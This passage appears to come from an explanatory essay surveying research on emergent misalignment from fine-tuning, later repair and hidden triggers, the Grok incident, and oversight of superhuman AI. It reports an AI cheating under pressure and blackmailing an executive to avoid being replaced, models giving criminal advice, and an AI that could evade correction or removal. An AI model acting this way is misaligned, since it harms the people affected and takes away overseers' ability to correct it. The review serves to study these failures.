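*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

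Wang and colleagues searched the model's internal activity for patterns that could explain the change. The most influential pattern was also active when the model processed the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The researchers suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that training it to give bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, including their other habits.

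In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to similar patterns in four other models and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, the models inherited the fault from human writing, and the developers' bad examples only brought it out. This kind of inheritance doesn't depend on the designers' own vices, so choosing more virtuous designers wouldn't prevent it.

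### How common the effect is

Estimates of how often these models misbehave vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues got their well-known figure of 20% from eight questions they selected after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting. On 48 questions Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

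Training on bad advice tends to affect a model more than training on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of prompts on other subjects after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for a small model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before this training, the model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time.

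Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models did so in both runs, and three more did in one run. The two that became misaligned in both runs were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). But the small model in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* has 7 billion, so small models can also be vulnerable to some kinds of bad examples.

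Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Researchers usually have another AI grade the answers, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the results depend on the questions, the grader and the score that counts as misaligned. They tested how thirteen sets of bad examples affected eight models, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Copies trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no change, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the misbehaviour.

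The experiments are weaker evidence that a small flaw can ruin a system, because every answer in the original training set was insecure. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared only once about a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was wrong. They caution that these are not safe limits, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much less bad data. When only 5% of the examples were bad, their behavioural test found no misalignment, but the internal pattern linked to villains had already become noticeably more active, an early sign of trouble that a developer relying on the test would have missed.

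### How far developers can reverse it

Wang and colleagues could quickly reverse most of the damage. When they fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on good health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. On a broader test, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds did not return to their original level.

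Preventing the fault may be easier than repairing it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour deteriorated. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%. Stopping early requires testing for problems outside the task, and a company that only wants a model that writes better code might not think to do that.

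Other results are a reason for caution about quick repairs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the repaired model again. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies only hid the fault, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger.

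These experiments show that developers can often correct a serious fault, but the conditions made this easier. The researchers had caused the fault, so they knew what to look for. They also had an undamaged copy for comparison, and the models couldn't block retraining. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward because the misbehaviour was already known and easy to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think humanity will get no second try with superintelligence, worry about a system whose developers would lack those advantages.

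### Faults that the public finds first

Companies sometimes find a fault in a system only after releasing it. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced an improved version of its chatbot Grok. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X and calling itself MechaHitler. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the episode to argue that AI safety depends too much on the good faith of whoever sets a system's values. The writer claims that Grok worked exactly as its owner intended, and adds that the US Department of Defense signed a contract with xAI the following week.

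The claim about intention goes too far, since xAI removed posts, apologised and changed Grok's instructions. An optimist could say that users noticed the fault within hours and the company corrected it within days. A pessimist could reply that no safeguard blocked the posts before people read them, and that losing a large customer might have made the company more careful than an apology would.

The essay also describes research published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The researchers put an unreleased version of Claude under pressure and found an internal pattern that they associated with desperation. When the model had an unsolvable task and a tight deadline, this pattern led it to cheat. In an invented scenario, it learned that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail. The essay traces the pattern to human writing about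 emotions.

This finding also supports both sides. The researchers found a pattern they could measure, which gives developers something to monitor. But nobody could have written a rule about it in advance, because nobody knew it existed. Devins and colleagues make a similar point about laws, whose designers can't list every use people will find for them.

Correction also becomes harder as AI systems become able to act. A company can delete an offensive post, although people may already have read it. But if an AI agent can move money or change other people's computers, the harm may be complete before anyone reads the record of its actions. People would then need to find faults faster than before.

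### A constitution that expects to be wrong

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that sets out the values and character it wants the model to have. Anthropic says in the document that parts of it may turn out to be badly mistaken and that it intends to revise them. It also asks Claude, during the present period of AI development, to put supporting human oversight ahead of its own broader ethical judgement. It asks this because training is imperfect, so Claude could end up with bad values without realising it, and nobody could correct those values if Claude trusted them above all else.

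This follows Chai's advice to design for correctability, and it resembles what Carlsmith says he would settle for, an AI that doesn't resist its overseers even if its values are slightly wrong. But Anthropic has to instil the willingness to accept correction through the same imperfect training that might fail to instil good values. Finding out whether the provision works therefore requires testing how Claude behaves, because the provision's wording can't show this.

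The Effective Altruism Forum essay praises Anthropic's constitution but objects that it leaves open who has the right to write one. It says Anthropic answers to no outside body for the document and can change it at any time. The essay also presents the constitution as the work of one philosopher, Amanda Askell. She was its main author, but several colleagues contributed, including Carlsmith, and Anthropic asked outside experts for comments. Their involvement weakens the complaint that one person decided everything, but the question of authority remains because people who comment on a draft can't reject it.

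The writer also says that Anthropic's researchers found thousands of contradictions when they tested how models trade one value against another. That research dates from 2025, so it can't show how well the constitution of January 2026 works. The essay's appeals to physics are weaker still. The writer claims that a fixed set of values must decay because closed systems tend towards disorder. But the second law of thermodynamics concerns heat and energy, and it doesn't make written rules decay.

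The writer's best evidence comes from helping to run Arbitrum, an online organisation whose members vote on its rules. Changing its constitution takes 37 days and a minimum level of participation, and anyone can check what changed. Only about 10% of members took part, and one large spending proposal passed because its supporters held enough votes. The writer concludes that people can improve a bad rule they made through a fair process, but will resist or evade even a good rule that somebody imposed on them.

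The writer therefore wants an independent body to convene ordinary people from many regions to consider an AI's most basic principles. The model is Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, whose recommendation on abortion went to a referendum and won about two thirds of the vote. Companies could still decide less basic matters themselves.

That division makes sense because some changes are urgent. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous instruction in the constitution, 37 days would be a long time to wait. But a company that can change the document overnight can also make it worse. An AI company could promise to make a few principles unamendable, as West Germany's Basic Law does, but outsiders would need a way to hold it to the promise.

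### Overseers who can't follow the ruler

Rost asks what would happen if people gave a limited public office to an AI far more capable than any human institution. The office might be to monitor threats to human survival or check that countries obey a treaty. National and local governments would keep all their other powers. People would have to renew the arrangement regularly and could legally suspend or abolish it. This AI would have much less power than a singleton that controls everything. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job, which leaves out the main worry of people who believe in value fragility, that an AI might have a badly wrong goal.

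Rost judges the arrangement by six standards: its authority must be legitimate, it must be accountable for its actions, people must be able to correct it, they must be able to contest what it does, it must stay within its assigned role, and the wider system of government must survive if it fails. Rost finds that it fails four of these for reasons that better engineering alone wouldn't remove, and that meeting the other two, accountability and correction, depends on solving technical problems that nobody has solved yet.

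Central banks show why ordinary experts are easier to govern than an AI whose decisions nobody could understand. A bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint somebody else. If one of these checks fails, another can still work, but they all require overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Legislators couldn't evaluate such an AI's explanations, and the AI might be able to influence the measures they used to judge it. Several checks would then fail together, as happened when the pension clerks shared a faulty manual, and adding another human check wouldn't help.

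The AI's success could also weaken the limits on its role. Legislatures might keep giving it new tasks because it had done earlier ones well, each time by a proper vote. In an emergency, it might act beyond its mandate and receive approval afterwards. Rost contrasts this with Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. A Roman dictator had a six-month limit and lived among people who could punish him if he overstayed. An AI that could defeat any attempt to remove it would obey such a limit only if it chose to.

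One could object that Rost takes the six standards from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and challenge their rulers, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failure reveals an assumption political theorists have never had to examine. That reply is fair as political theory, but it doesn't show that government by such an AI would end in catastrophe, and Rost doesn't claim that it would.

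In the weak-to-strong experiments, a supervisor that understands less than its student can still get useful work out of it, so overseers don't become powerless as soon as an AI surpasses them. But the experiments also suggest that overseers' influence shrinks as the gap widens, which is the trend that concerns Rost.

Rost calls a single AI in this office "a catastrophic single point of failure", because its failure could spread through everything that depends on it. Rost thinks institutional design might solve this problem, unlike the problem of decisions nobody can understand. For example, several AI systems with different objectives could check one another. The systems would also need different weaknesses, but they might share the same ones if one company built them all from the same original model or trained each on the others' output.
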